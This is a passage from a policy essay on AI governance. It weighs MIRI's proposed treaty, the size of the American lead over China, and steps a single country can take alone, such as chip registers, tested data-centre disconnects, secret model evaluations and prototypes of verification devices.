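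**The leading country would lose its lead under MIRI's treaty.** This is much less true of monitored facilities without a training ban, because companies would continue to compete inside them. The United States would give up some secrecy and, if it let China use the off switch, some control. Hendrycks and colleagues would add that a lead large enough to be decisive would invite sabotage anyway. An American official could still answer that a six-month lead is better than none, which is hard to refute for anyone who thinks the main danger is China developing advanced AI first.

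### What one country can do alone

If the estimate of a six-month American lead is right, a long American halt without China would lose more than it gained, unless it persuaded China to follow. But shutting down one developer's systems for a week to contain an incident would use up about 4% of that lead, even if every other American company stopped too.

The United States also has the most to gain from preparing alone, because most of the world's advanced clusters are on its territory. A domestic chip register and a tested disconnect at each large site would let it shut down most of them without anyone else's permission. Neither measure would slow American developers much or reveal anything to China. If negotiations began later, American officials would already know which chips were in the country.

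Harack and colleagues recommend other steps that a state can take by itself. It can build its own expertise in AI and verification, develop tests for AI models while keeping parts of those tests secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, and support common standards for verification equipment. New AI data centres should be built away from military sites, because moving them later would be expensive. These steps are worth taking even if a government expects every treaty to fail, because its own regulators could use the same tests and equipment.

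Countries with few chips can contribute in other ways. The Netherlands and Taiwan can require records from buyers of their machines and chips. Britain can share its institute's testing, as Burnham has offered, or pay engineers to build and attack a prototype of the network devices that Harack and colleagues describe. If the prototype needs only months of work, it could be ready before Britain's G20 presidency ends, which would give negotiators a working device to discuss.
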